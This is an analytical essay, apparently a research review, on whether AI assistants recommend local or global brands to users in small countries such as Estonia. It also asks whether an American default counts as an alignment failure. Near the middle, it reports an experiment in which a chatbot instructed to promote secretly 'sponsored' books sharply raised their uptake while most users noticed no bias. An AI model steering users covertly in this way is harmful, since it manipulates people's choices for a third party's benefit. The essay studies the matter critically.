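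Żatuchin runs the AI visibility firm Rankfor.AI, which benefits from a finding that firms should check their visibility in several languages. He reports that the June study had no external funding and that the company had no influence on it. He also classified each brand by hand as global or a local champion, although a few doubtful cases would not explain such a large difference.

More seriously, it is uncertain how much of the 0.80 is due to language alone. The study sent its questions through the developers' APIs, which do not pass on a location. If the English questions did not name Estonia, nothing in them pointed to Estonian shops, whereas the Estonian questions suggested the country by their language. The increase would then reflect the lack of a country in the English questions as much as the change of language. If the English questions did name Estonia, the result would be more troubling,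 because the models' answers would have failed to take the stated country into account. In his later audit of citations from the same 66 brands, Żatuchin acknowledges that the conditions of the questions cannot be fully reconstructed from the exported data.

Data from ordinary users' conversations also point to strong local differences. Profound (2026), another firm that sells AI visibility services, compared the most visible brands in different markets. In 24 of 30 industries, at least one European market had a top brand outside the American top five. Groceries, banking and airlines were among the industries with the clearest local patterns. The figure makes it unlikely that Europeans usually get the American list, but it doesn't show how often they get local names, because one such market is enough for an industry to count.

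### Separating the language from the location

*The Language of the Question Selects the Market* (Żatuchin, 2026) reports a later experiment that varied language and location independently. In August 2026, Żatuchin used ChatGPT without logging in, through internet connections in Berlin, Oslo, Istanbul and Tallinn. He asked for accounting software for freelancers six times in each combination of city and language. Rankfor.AI paid for the connections and the use of OpenAI's API.

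| Connection | Asked in the national language | Asked in English |
|---|---|---|
| Berlin | Lexware, sevdesk and Papierkram in all 6 answers, no global brand | FreshBooks and Wave in all 6, Lexware and sevdesk in 3 each |
| Oslo | Fiken, Tripletex and Conta in all 6, no global brand | FreshBooks, QuickBooks and Wave in all 6, Fiken in 1 |
| Istanbul | Paraşüt and Logo in all 6, no global brand | FreshBooks, QuickBooks and Xero in all 6, no Turkish brand |
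| Tallinn | Merit Aktiva in all 6, SimplBooks and Directo in 5 each, Xero in 1 | FreshBooks, QuickBooks and Wave in all 6, no Estonian brand |

The sample is small, with six answers per combination, but a freelancer in Tallinn who switches from Estonian to English gets almost completely different recommendations.

The user's location also affected the answers, independently of language. When the question was in Turkish but came from Berlin, ChatGPT answered in Turkish and named the German suppliers Lexware and sevdesk in five of six answers. It opened with a phrase meaning "if you work as a freelancer in Germany". When the question was in Russian and came from Tallinn, ChatGPT named an Estonian supplier in four of six answers, a Russian one in none, and global brands in all six. For this kind of product, ChatGPT did not assume that Turkish speakers live in Turkey or Russian speakers in Russia,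 though it named Estonian suppliers less reliably when the question was in Russian than when it was in Estonian.

The English answers differed from those in the other languages. In two of the six English answers from Tallinn, ChatGPT noted that the user was in Estonia and gave Estonian rules on VAT and electronic invoices as a reason to choose locally focused software, but then listed five global products and no Estonian one. This resembles the 2024 result, in which most of the models preferred "a local brand" but did not have to name one.

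In these two answers, ChatGPT had the right country and still named no Estonian firm. This also shows a weakness in the earlier calculation for Selver, which treated the default country and the choice of shops as independent causes. The language may affect which names a model produces even when it has the right country. That would fit the evidence that models recall local facts better in the local language, though two answers are a very small sample.

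Publishing in English may not get local firms into assistants' English answers, despite advice that it will. Żatuchin had expected some Estonian suppliers to appear in the English answers because they sell to foreigners who run Estonian companies online through the country's e-Residency programme, and publish English documentation for them, but none appeared. This evidence covers only one product category in one city.

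He asked the same kind of question about project management software for a small marketing agency. No local supplier appeared in any city or language, although Germany has awork and Stackfield and Estonia has Scoro. ChatGPT named ClickUp and Asana almost everywhere. Żatuchin suggests that regulation explains the difference, since accounting software has to follow national tax rules and project management software does not.

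That is plausible, but the two categories differ in other ways. An agency in Oslo can use Asana as easily as one in Chicago, so leaving out Norwegian products may do the user no harm. A third category, with local suppliers but few national rules, would help to separate the explanations. Groceries and gyms roughly fit, because a shop or gym has to be near the user regardless of regulation. Both are among the industries in which Profound found the clearest local patterns, which suggests that regulation is not the only reason assistants name local firms.

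### Why the counts disagree

The studies differ in several conditions at once.

| Study | Language of the question | Information about the country | Live search | Age of the models | Names that dominated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kamruzzaman and colleagues, shopping question | English | The user states it | No | 2024 | "Local brand" in three of four models |
| Rienecker and colleagues | English | A Swedish connection | Unclear | Early 2025 | American firms on most topics |
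| Żatuchin, June 2026 | 12 languages | No location passed on | Yes | Spring 2026 | Local champions in their home language |
| Żatuchin, August 2026, accounting | English and four national languages, among others | The connection | Possible | Summer 2026 | Local firms in national languages, global ones in English |
| Parikh | English | None | No | Autumn 2026 | Brands sold in the United States |

The language of the question explains most of the apparent conflict. Assistants named mainly American or global firms in the three studies that used English questions without stating a country, and in the English part of the June study. They named the leading local firms when the questions were in the local language. An English-speaking resident of Tallinn and an Estonian-speaking neighbour could therefore disagree about whether ChatGPT names any Estonian firms, even if both describe their experience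 correctly.

The age of the models explains less. Verizon and T-Mobile were the phone companies that models named most often in March 2025, and they were again the most common answers from 102 models in autumn 2026. Stronger models evidently still default to the American market when the question is in English and gives no country.

The effect of stating the country is harder to judge. It was large in a 2024 test, but that test involved no actual local names. None of the newer studies separately reports results for prompts written in English that add "I live in Estonia". This is the most useful comparison still missing, because it would show whether New Zealanders can get local recommendations just by mentioning their country.

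Live search could produce part of the language effect, since a question in Estonian is more likely to lead to Estonian pages. Żatuchin could not test this in August because the answers from ChatGPT's website gave him no citations.

These findings don't rule out reports that market leaders are missing from answers in their own language, as Allegro was in the Polish test. An average increase of 0.80 allows for exceptions, and the project management results show that whole categories can lack local names. Answers also vary by chance. When Żatuchin asked each of six English questions six times in identical wording, the top recommendation changed at least once for four of them, both on ChatGPT's website and through the programming interface. A single answer is therefore weak evidence of whether ChatGPT usually includes Allegro.

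Counting names can also mislead, because some Turkish suppliers have names that are ordinary words, such as Kolay, which means "easy". Żatuchin first counted Kolay in four of the six Turkish answers from Berlin, then noticed that the word was the adjective in every case.

### Well-known brands against unknown ones

A local firm that an assistant considers still has to compete with better-known names. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) tested the effect of a familiar name by giving GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash lists of ten skincare products, one from a real brand such as CeraVe and nine from invented brands. All ten had the same price, customer rating, number of reviews and ingredients. The models chose the real brand in all 670 trials, whereas a model that ignored names would have chosen it about 10% of the time.

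The same happened in Chinese, where the models were less familiar with some of the brands. When asked in Chinese for the best sunscreens, they put the American brand EltaMD among their top five at most 20% of the time, but they still chose it every time over the invented names. A model that doesn't name a local firm such as Selver unprompted might therefore still favour it over an unknown shop when both are listed. But Selver's rivals in an answer are more likely to be international platforms, which are more familiar to the model.

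Well-known brands had a much smaller advantage when the products differed. The invented brand won 64% of direct comparisons when its customer rating was a tenth of a star higher, and it won about 97% of the time when it was clearly better overall. Chu and Hou conclude that a well-known name matters mainly when products otherwise look the same. They found a similar pattern for USB cables and batteries.

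The results behind these averages varied widely between models. When its rating was a tenth of a star higher, the invented brand won 92% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 83% with Gemini, but only 22% with Claude. Even with the largest rating advantage Chu and Hou tested, it won no more than 42.5% of the time with Claude. One assistant could therefore recommend a small firm with slightly better reviews often, while another rarely does.

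The models also recommended products on the basis of false claims. When all the product facts were the same but an invented brand's description cited a nonexistent clinical trial, that brand won 73% of the time. Mentioning limited stock had little effect. When one invented brand made false claims, the real brand's share fell from 100% to about 20%, but when all nine did, the benefit disappeared and the real brand's share recovered to 94%. When only some did, the invented brands with plain descriptions received no recommendations. Honest small firms could therefore lose recommendations both to famous brands and to rivals that make false claims.

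These experiments gave the models a complete set of comparable facts about every product. An ordinary shopper just asks which grocer to use, so the assistant has to remember the facts or find them. Chu and Hou tried a simple version of this by adding a search program that chose which products the model would see and gave no weight to fame. When it passed only five of the ten products to the model, the real brand was never among them, so the model couldn't recommend it. A local shop can be left out in the same way, whatever its rating.

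A Tallinn grocer's most important advantage over a foreign delivery service is that it delivers to the user's address. Chu and Hou varied ratings, prices, reviews and ingredients, but every product in their lists was equally available. Their results suggest that a clear practical advantage can outweigh a famous name when the model is given the relevant information. Nobody has used this method to test whether assistants give availability as much weight as a tenth of a star in ratings.

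## What makes a recommendation good for a local user

Whether a list of recommendations is skewed depends on the standard used to judge it. An answer that ranks an international delivery platform above the Estonian supermarket chain Selver looks biased to someone who expects the grocers Estonians use most, but reasonable to someone who expects the world's largest firms.

### Five yardsticks

People judge recommendations by at least five standards, often without saying which:

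- World market share: how much the firm sells across all countries.
- Home market share: how much it sells in the user's own country.
- Tested quality: how well the product does in independent tests or, failing that, in customer ratings.
- Availability and price at the user's address: whether this user can get it, and what it costs with delivery.
- The user's considered preference: what the user would choose after learning the relevant facts and thinking them over.

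World and home market share both measure a firm's popularity, but in different populations. Unlike a large world share, a large home share also implies that many residents can use the firm.

A product's tested quality can differ sharply from its fame. CHOICE's *Can you trust AI to recommend products?* compares chatbots' suggestions from October 2024 with the Australian consumer group's own laboratory results. ChatGPT "highly recommended" a Samsung robot vacuum that had scored 25% for picking up pet hair, the joint second-worst result in the group's latest review. Meta AI suggested a bassinet and a portable cot that had failed the group's safety tests, although the companies behind both products dispute those results. Morgan's *AI told us to buy these 8 products* describes a similar check by the British group Which?, whose experts thought that fewer than half the searches they analysed gave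 a good set of products. Both checks used old models, both articles concentrate on the worst picks, and both groups sell access to their own reviews. Laboratories also tend to test products sold in many countries, such as vacuum cleaners, and seldom a grocer or a mechanic in one town.

Availability can be hard to establish, even within the European Union. EU rules from 2018 restrict geo-blocking, the practice of refusing online customers because of where they live. But the rules do not cover cross-border delivery of physical goods (European Court of Auditors, 2025), and a trader may decide not to sell to customers in other member states (Eunews, 2025). A German shop with the best washing machine at the best price can therefore refuse to deliver it to Tartu. Penalties for breaking the rules also vary, from as little as €26 in some countries to €5 million in others (Euronews, 2025).

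A considered preference can include things no product test measures, such as where a firm comes from. *How will European consumers react to US tariffs?* (Baumann, Caprari and colleagues, 2025) used a March 2025 survey and found that many consumers were very willing to switch away from American products. Later that year, about 26% of respondents said they had done so, according to *Euro zone consumers cut spending on tariff fears, shun US goods* (Koranyi, 2025). An American product with the highest test score may be a poor recommendation for these consumers but the best one for a neighbour who doesn't care about origin.

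### ChoiceEval and the world's best-sellers

Rienecker and colleagues also compared their ChoiceEval lists with outside figures, to check whether world leadership could explain the American names.

| Topic | Outside figure | What the models recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Weekend trips | Of the ten cities with the most international visitors, eight are in Asia and two in Europe | GPT-4o's top ten: nine American cities and Barcelona. Gemini's: ten American cities |
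| Universities | The QS world ranking's top ten has five European, four American and one Asian | Mostly American |
| Running shoes | The ten largest brands by sales include four American, three European and three Asian | Mostly American |
| Electric cars | BYD, a Chinese firm, sells the most worldwide | Tesla most often, from all three models |
| Hotel chains | No figure, only the names of two large Asian groups | Marriott most often, from all three models |

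The comparison does what the researchers wanted for weekend trips and universities, because it rules out the explanation that those lists simply reflect American cities and universities leading the world. It is weaker for shoes, because the sales figures come from a ranking of footwear companies by revenue, which counts boots and sandals as well as running shoes. The ranking's source covers publicly traded companies, so it would leave out Gemini's top recommendation, Brooks, which belongs to the investment company Berkshire Hathaway. The hotel comparison has no numbers.

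World figures are a poor guide to what an assistant should recommend to an individual user, and an assistant could match them exactly and still give bad recommendations to almost everyone in a small country. If it matched the tourism figures, it would suggest eight Asian cities to someone in Stockholm planning a weekend trip. The world's largest mobile operator by subscribers is China Mobile, which is no more useful to a Swedish household than Verizon. The Estonian supermarket chain Selver has such a small share of world grocery sales that an assistant following world market share would never mention it, even to someone who lives next door to a branch.

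### Three grocers and five answers

Different measures of a good recommendation can give very different results. Suppose a foreign platform, a national chain and a farmers' co-operative all deliver groceries in a small country.

| | Foreign platform | National chain | Co-operative |
|---|---|---|---|
| World sales | €20 billion | €400 million | €30 million |
| Share of the home market | 20% | 65% | 15% |
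| Score in an independent test, out of 100 | 88 | 80 | 84 |
| Addresses it delivers to | 50% | 95% | 70% |
| Price of a weekly shop with delivery | €78 | €80 | €92 |

The platform ranks first by world market share and tested quality, while the chain ranks first by home market share. By availability and price, the best choice depends on the household. The platform is cheapest for the half of the country it reaches, and the chain is cheapest for nearly everyone else. A household that wants food from nearby farms and, on reflection, will pay €12 a week more than the chain charges should choose the co-operative.

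Now suppose the assistant can name only one service and doesn't know the address. If a service that doesn't deliver is worth nothing to the user, its expected value is its test score multiplied by the share of addresses it reaches:

- Foreign platform: 88 × 0.50 = 44
- National chain: 80 × 0.95 = 76
- Co-operative: 84 × 0.70 ≈ 59

The chain is the better recommendation when the user's address is unknown. The platform serves only half the addresses, so it would need a score of 152 out of 100 to match the chain. But if the user gives an address within the platform's area, the platform's 88 beats the chain's 80. Here, knowing the user's address matters more than any improvement in the reviews.

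Treating a failed delivery as worth nothing exaggerates the loss when the assistant gives a list. A user who finds that the platform doesn't deliver can try the next name after losing a few minutes. At most 5% of households are left without a usable service if the chain is anywhere on the list, compared with half if the list contains only foreign platforms with the same delivery area. For this user, whether the list includes a usable service matters more than which name comes first.

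### When the global name is right, and when it isn't

A global product is sometimes better than the local alternatives, and a user in a small country has as much reason to want it as anyone else. This is most likely for products that work the same everywhere, such as laptops or project management software. Some users also want an international brand for its own sake, or need a product that works when they travel.

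There is usually more evidence about a global product than a local one. Suppose a local brand averages 4.6 stars from 12 reviews, a global brand averages 4.5 stars from 12,000, and individual ratings typically vary by about one star. The uncertainty in each average is roughly that variation divided by the square root of the number of reviews, which is 0.29 stars for the local brand and 0.01 for the global one. The local brand's lead of 0.1 stars could easily be luck, so a cautious buyer could reasonably choose the global brand. But if every buyer reasoned this way, a new local firm would never collect enough reviews.

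For many other purchases, the best product worldwide is the wrong one to recommend to a local user. The seller may not deliver to the user's country, or delivery may be slow and incur customs duty. EU law gives buyers a guarantee of at least two years from the seller, but someone in Tartu would struggle to enforce it against a shop in Ohio. A washing machine that scores well in tests is a worse purchase if no one nearby can repair it. For an Estonian freelancer, popular accounting software that can't handle Estonian VAT is worse than an ordinary Estonian program. In 2024, CHOICE found that the chatbots named product models that were not widely available in Australia unless the question was specific enough.

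### Popularity bias in recommender systems

Online shops and streaming services have used recommender systems, programs that choose items for each user from a catalogue, since long before AI assistants. In *A survey on popularity bias in recommender systems*, Klimashevskaia, Jannach and colleagues (2023) reviewed 123 papers on these systems' tendency to favour popular items. Most of the papers assumed that this tendency was harmful in itself. Klimashevskaia and colleagues disagree. They argue that popular items are often popular because they are good or cheap, and that they are a sensible first suggestion for a new user about whom the system has no information. They propose calling the tendency bias only when it limits the system's value or harms someone involved.

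That definition requires a decision about whose interests count. Schirmer, Martynec and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences*, distinguish how popular the recommended items are overall, how unevenly recommendations are spread over the catalogue, and how far they depart from one user's own taste. A common measure of the departure from a user's taste is

popularity lift = (average popularity of recommended items − average popularity of the user's past choices) ÷ average popularity of the user's past choices

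If a user's usual music has 2,000 listeners per artist and the recommended artists average 10,000, the lift is 4. A lift of 0 means that the averages match, but this can be misleading because someone who likes both superstars and unknowns can have the same average as someone who likes only moderately popular artists. In data on music, films and anime, *Investigating Popularity Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems Employed in the Entertainment Domain* (2025) found that users with little interest in popular items received the most popularity-biased recommendations.

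Language models may be less prone to popularity bias than older systems. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (Che et al., 2026) reports that their bias is weaker than that of traditional recommenders, and that instructing them to suggest less popular films weakens it further. In *EchoTrace* (2026), a system that took its recommendations directly from a language model left popularity bias unchanged or slightly reduced it, but also invented items, at rates of 4% to 13%.

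A less popular recommendation isn't necessarily more local. Selver is popular among Estonians, so a system that learned only from Estonian shoppers would recommend it for that reason. An assistant told to avoid famous names might replace Walmart with an obscure American grocer. Parikh's models did something similar when they picked Ally Bank over Chase. The important factor is which population's favourites the assistant has learned, and research that measures popularity across a single worldwide catalogue can miss this.

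### Harm to users and harm to firms

In the example of the three grocers, suppose 1,000 households ask an assistant that always recommends only the foreign platform. For the 500 within its delivery area, this is good advice by price and test score, but the chain and the co-operative lose orders. The other 500 waste some time and then mostly order from the chain, which loses little. So the advice mainly harms local firms in the half of the country where the platform delivers, and users in the other half. Counting the foreign names in the answers would not reveal this difference.

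Research on two-sided platforms, which connect sellers with customers, considers the interests of each group separately. *Towards Fair Recommendation in Two-Sided Platforms* (2022) measures a seller's exposure by the number of customers who receive a recommendation for that seller. With *m* customers and *k* recommendations each, total exposure is always *m* × *k*, so one seller can gain exposure only if another loses it. *FairRec* (2020) found that lists chosen purely for customers' benefit can leave sellers with very unequal exposure. For example, if three services score 80, 79 and 79 and the assistant always names only the best, the first gets all the exposure for a one-point advantage.

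Sharing exposure more evenly in such a case would leave customers almost as well off. *Equity by Design?* (2026) cites an earlier finding that, under certain conditions, guaranteeing sellers a minimum of exposure left customers no worse off, though it adds that real markets are more varied than the models behind such results. With the three grocers, equal exposure would be a bad idea because it would send households to a platform that can't reach them. Klimashevskaia and colleagues make the related objection that some items are unpopular because they are poor, and that promoting them would not be fair by anyone's standard.

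Assistants also lack the fixed catalogue of sellers that these methods rely on. *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026) observes that there is no shelf, search ranking or inventory for a firm to inspect. A small grocer can only find out whether an assistant names their shop by asking it many times, or by paying an AI visibility firm to do so.

Variety in the market is a separate matter. An assistant that always recommended the national chain would do well if judged by home market share, but it would hurt the co-operative as much as a bias toward foreign companies does. Less variety can eventually harm users too. If the platform takes most of the orders in the city, where deliveries are cheap, the chain might drop its costly rural routes. Rural households would then lose their only service, even if they had never received a bad recommendation.

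### Whether people follow the advice

These harms are small if users ignore what assistants recommend. Shopping is also a small part of what people ask about. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) cites a large 2025 measurement in which product and service recommendations made up roughly 2% of ChatGPT conversations.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments in which 2,012 people chose an e-book to receive from a real catalogue. The researchers secretly designated a random fifth of the books as "sponsored". When an ordinary search page moved those books up, 22.4% of people chose one, about what chance would produce. When a chatbot showed them first but described them neutrally, 26.8% did, and the difference from search could be due to chance. When the researchers told the chatbot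 to actively promote them, 61.2% chose one, and fewer than one in four people in that group noticed any bias.

So what an assistant writes about a firm may matter much more than whether it lists the firm first. Assistants differ greatly in how often they express a personal preference, such as "my pick". Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent 117 product questions, most of them in English, from the Netherlands in September 2026. ChatGPT expressed a preference in 79% of its answers that named a product, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for Google's AI Overviews. Such phrases are milder than the sales talk in the book experiment, so their effect is probably smaller.

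Advice about money also has a partial effect. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 South Korean employees to invest an imaginary pension, randomly showed them either a cautious or an aggressive AI recommendation, and let them revise their choices. The gap between the two groups' final portfolios was about 37% of the gap between the recommendations. Adding a short explanation made no detectable difference, which suggests that giving reasons is not always enough to persuade. The two groups' portfolios differed in risk and expected return, but showed no detectable difference in return relative to risk.

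*From Prompt to Purchase* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026) provides the closest evidence on ordinary shopping. Iannelli and Ai both work for Scrunch AI, which sells AI visibility services. They tracked volunteers' conversations and web browsing in two English-speaking markets. After an assistant recommended a brand that a user had not recently looked at, the share of users who searched for it within a week rose from 2.9% to 7.2%. Visits to the brand's own site rose by 2.4 percentage points, and visits to its pages at retailers rose by 1.0 point. Similar brands that the same answers left out gained 0.3 to 0.6 points. In a broader analysis of all mentions, brands named later in a list gained about as many searches as the first.

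These figures suggest that a local firm loses more by being left out than by coming third. However, the study was not randomised, so some users may have become interested in the brand for another reason during the same session. The study also reports no panel size and had no data on purchases.

### Feedback effects on markets

If people follow recommendations, the recommended firms gain customers, reviews and press coverage, which can make later recommendations of the same firms more likely. Recommender systems offer some evidence of this. Klimashevskaia and colleagues describe a field test at a North American online retailer in which recommendations increased sales of niche products but increased sales of popular ones even more, so the niche sellers lost market share.

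In *Oh, Behave!*, Lesota, Geiger and colleagues (2024) simulated the cycle for music from different countries. They started with the listening histories of about 12,000 people. In each of 100 rounds, they had a recommender suggest tracks, added one suggestion to each person's history and retrained the recommender. Music from the listener's own country made up 18% of the original histories. With one type of recommender, its share of the recommendations fell by about 40%, to roughly 11%, while the American share rose by 17%. With another type, neither share changed significantly. Listeners in less represented countries, such as Finland, were the most affected in the long run.

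The recommender that best matched listeners' taste for popular or obscure music was the worst at matching the mix of countries in their listening. This supports the point about Selver that correcting for popularity doesn't necessarily bring back local names. American tracks replaced only part of the lost local music, and tracks from other foreign countries replaced much of it. However, the simulation is old and didn't include assistants or real listeners reacting to what they heard.

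Assistants' answers vary, which may weaken some of this concentration of demand. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues repeated a question to ChatGPT, on average only 18% of the products named across two answers appeared in both. The true overlap is at least that high, because different spellings of one product counted as different products. However, the same few brands could appear every time even if the phone models vary, and Rienecker and colleagues found very stable brand rankings when they repeated their questions about laptops. Assistants that make purchases themselves could concentrate demand further. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) cites early evidence that they favour a few typical products, and that a model update can shift market shares substantially. A small firm that depends on one assistant could therefore suddenly lose many of its customers.

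Better recommendations for individual users don't guarantee that users benefit overall, because firms may adjust their prices in response. In the theoretical model in *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026), consumers can end up worse off even when AI compares products more accurately than they would.

### Missing evidence on losses

No study here follows people in a small country from a recommendation to a purchase and measures what a poor recommendation cost them. The consumer groups' checks identify bad products but not the people who bought them. Which? put 40 consumer questions to six AI tools in 2025 and warned that following their advice could prove costly, which is a risk rather than a measured loss. Research on recommender systems has the same weakness. Klimashevskaia and colleagues found that it relies almost entirely on computer experiments and very rarely on users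 or field tests.

There is even less evidence on local firms. If an Estonian grocer loses sales, the cause could be an assistant's recommendations, a competitor's advertising or a wet summer. The grocer can't tell which from its web traffic, because most people who follow up a recommendation search for the name instead of clicking a link. European regulation may provide better data. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, which brings independent audits and access to data for researchers. Researchers could then compare users who were recommended a local firm with similar users who weren't, and ask both groups whether they found a service that delivered, what they paid and whether they would choose it again.

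## Whether this is an alignment failure

A New Zealander who asks for the emergency number and gets only 911 has received a bad answer. Whether this is also an alignment failure depends on what alignment means and why the assistant gave that answer. The classification matters in practice because more data about New Zealand would help a model that hasn't learned the country's emergency number, but may not help one that has learned it and still answers for the United States.

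### Three senses of alignment

Under the narrowest common definition, an AI is aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants, regardless of its knowledge or skill. A hotel receptionist who sends a guest to a restaurant that closed last week has made a mistake but was still trying to help. Trying to help also includes judging when to ask a question. A good receptionist asks about allergies before recommending a seafood restaurant, but doesn't ask questions that wouldn't affect the recommendation.

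It is hard to establish what a language model is trying to do, or whether it has aims at all, but a behavioural test can serve as a rough substitute. If a model has learned the local answer and has a clear sign of where the user lives, but still answers for another country, missing information does not explain the error. The test can wrongly count a lapse as an alignment failure, since people also fail to think of things they know while doing their best.

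In a second sense, an assistant's behaviour is an alignment failure if it falls short of the standard its developer has published. This is easier to check, because anyone can read the standard and try the assistant. But the developer writes the standard, so an assistant could fully meet it and still serve Estonians badly.

Pluralistic alignment, a third sense, means serving people whose values differ. An assistant can do this by presenting the range of reasonable answers, by adopting the perspective a user asks for, or by giving each answer as often as people in some population would give it. The first two suit a question about what to bring to dinner in Malaysia, where wine would please some hosts and offend others. The last is useful for imitating an opinion survey but not for advising one person, who would sometimes get a minority's answer for no reason. Many bad local answers don't involve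 values, though, such as giving a user in Mexico the emergency number for Spain.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 edition), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, acknowledges that an assistant "rarely has complete knowledge of the user's intent, values, or context". The assistant should therefore weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question. It should first try to fill the gap from context or a search, and ask the user only if the answer is still unclear.

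Two of the examples resemble the problem of the unnamed country. When a user asks about popular colleges in Rochester, the assistant should answer for Rochester, New York, name the state, and offer to switch if the user meant another Rochester. Asking which one the user means counts as a mistake. When a user asks who is on the roster of "the giants", the assistant should ask which of several baseball and football teams the user means, unless it already knows, and guessing without context counts as a mistake.

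An assistant follows the Rochester example if it answers a question about tax deadlines for the United States, labels the answer as American and offers to switch to another country. OpenAI's standard therefore allows an American default in some cases, if the assistant states it. In Mor-Lan and colleagues' test, the reply that listed the Korean, American and Japanese phone codes would probably pass. The reply that gave a French speaker the date of the American constitution would not, unless it named the country.

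OpenAI asks for "proper cultural context" and respect when an assistant presents less mainstream traditions, such as the *jirga*, a council of elders in Afghanistan. This guards against contempt for a custom, but it doesn't require an assistant to recommend Estonian shops to Estonians. OpenAI comes closer to that in *Our approach to localization*, where it writes that AI needs to be "locally relevant" in its language, its respect for local laws and the cultural norms it reflects.

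The passage on users' interests fits the problem best. If a conversation seems to be moving away from a user's long-term goals, the assistant should briefly mention it, which can include pointing out "limitations or defaults that may hinder the user's objectives". OpenAI's example is the default of presenting both sides of an argument, but a default country can hinder a user at least as much.

These rules differ in force. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list five levels of authority, with guidelines at the bottom. The advice on assumptions and defaults is a guideline, so the context of a conversation can override it. The rule against misleading people is one level higher, and only an explicit instruction can override it. The release notes also record an August 2026 update that added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

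Anthropic's *Claude's constitution* has a similar purpose, although Anthropic wrote it mainly for the model to read. Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals" and commits to being open about the differences, for example in its published system cards. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI likewise acknowledges that training can lag behind the standard, cannot cover every situation, and sometimes teaches the opposite of what the company intended, which it treats as "a serious bug". A breach of the published standard is therefore a sign that training has fallen short, not necessarily that the company meant something else.

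Both the standard and the narrow senses of alignment concern users, so they mostly leave out local firms' losses. An assistant that promoted Estonian grocers to strengthen the Estonian economy would be pursuing a goal its user had not set. OpenAI explicitly does not want this. It writes that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal and that its models should not pursue it by themselves.

### The argument in five premises

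The case for calling a foreign answer an alignment failure runs as follows:

1. The assistant's job is to serve the user who is asking.
2. That user wants an answer that holds where they live.
3. The model has that answer or can find it.
4. It gives the answer for a larger market anyway.
5. The developer's choices cause this.

If the first four premises are true, the assistant fails its user for some reason other than ignorance. That is enough for an alignment failure in the narrow sense, since a system can acquire the wrong aims by accident. The fifth premise adds that the developer is responsible.

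An opponent of the first premise can argue that a default which suits most users, such as France for questions in French, may be the best service overall, but this is convincing only when the user has given no clue about where they are. Once a user in Lausanne mentions Swiss francs, an answer for France no longer serves that user, and no other user benefits from it. Businesses that build products on a model also have a say, because OpenAI ranks their instructions above the user's, but that is not a reason to ignore evidence about the person asking. OpenAI also commits to optimising replies for the user's benefit and not for revenue.

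The second premise is false for some users. An Estonian in Toronto may be renewing an Estonian passport, and someone who wants a laptop may not care which country's buyers like it best. The premise works better as a presumption that is strong for tax deadlines and grocery delivery and weak for laptops. People who ask about a foreign country usually know to name it, while people who ask about home tend to take the country for granted. So if a question names no country, the user's own is the best guess, although the assistant still has to work out which one that is.

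Evidence on the third premise is mixed, because models often don't have the answer. On Branco and colleagues' Portuguese questions, telling Gemini 2.5 Flash to assume a Portuguese context removed about 65% of its errors, so in those cases the model had the answer but wasn't using it. Missing knowledge or misunderstood questions better explain the remaining third. The proportions could be quite different for everyday requests.

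"Can find it" also needs a limit, because an ordinary chat can't find an answer that takes 160 actions, as in the Telugu shopping task. What an assistant can recall may also depend on the language. ChatGPT named Merit Aktiva, an Estonian accounting program, in every Estonian answer from Tallinn and in none of the English ones. It evidently had the name in some sense, but it may have been like a person who can remember a word in only one of their languages, which isn't being unhelpful.

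The fourth premise requires the model to have had some sign of the user's country. When a New Zealander types a question in English and the app passes on no location, the model isn't disregarding the user's country. In Mor-Lan and colleagues' test, the American answer appeared alongside a correct local one more often than it replaced one. The clearest cases of disregard are Żatuchin's two English answers from Tallinn that described Estonian VAT rules but listed only global products, though two answers are too few to show how common this is.

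On the fifth premise, probably nobody decided that New Zealanders should be told to call 911. The web contains far more American text than New Zealand text, and a model trained to predict that text will reflect the imbalance. But developers decide how to filter the text, who rates the answers, where the assistant searches and whether the app gives it the user's location. Instruction tuning increased US bias in every family of models that Mor-Lan and colleagues compared, so the web is not the only cause. A developer that has measured the US default and leaves it in place is also making a choice, though it may not have a perfect alternative.

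### A lack of capability

Many people in the field would describe all this as a lack of skill that better models will fix. On this view, calling it an alignment failure makes an ordinary error sound sinister. The Basque results support this view, since scores on local questions rose during 2024 even though no large developer is known to have worked on Basque trivia. The explicit-implicit gap was also smaller in larger models of the same generation. Working out where someone lives from a dish, a currency or a turn of phrase is a skill too, and there is no obvious reason why it should stop improving.

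However, lack of ability can't be the whole explanation. Larger models showed more US bias than smaller ones in Mor-Lan and colleagues' comparison, and Claude Opus 5.5 never used the web search available to it when answering Parikh's product questions.

OpenAI argues that intelligence can often replace detailed rules in mathematics, where answers are right or wrong, but cannot determine which trade-offs to make between values. Deciding how to answer French-speaking users who give no clue about their country involves such a trade-off. Always answering for France minimises the number of errors but fails Swiss users every time, while listing several countries avoids this but makes answers longer for everyone. A more capable model could predict the effects of each policy more accurately, but someone would still have to decide how much weight to give errors that affect Swiss users.

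### An ambiguous question

The question "Which bank is best?" has no correct answer without a country. The user knows the country and can add it in three words, while the assistant can only guess. Guessing from someone's language or spelling can lead to mistakes that people resent, and reading their location raises privacy questions. It seems reasonable to leave it to the user to specify the country.

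This works for users who know that the assistant needs the information. Many will not know, because a neighbour or a local shop assistant would never need it. New Zealanders also have to remember to name their country every time, while Americans can usually get a usable answer without naming theirs.

The cost-weighing that OpenAI recommends suggests what an assistant should do with such a question. Let *p* be the chance that the assistant guesses the right country. A wrong answer costs the user *C* if nothing reveals the mistake, but only *r* if a label lets the user notice and correct it. Reading the label costs *s*, and answering a question from the assistant costs *a*. The expected costs are then:

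- Guess without saying so: (1 − p) × C
- Guess and state the country: s + (1 − p) × r
- Ask first: a

Suppose, with invented figures, that it takes two hours to sort out a missed tax deadline, 20 seconds to correct a labelled answer, one second to read the label and 10 seconds to answer a question.

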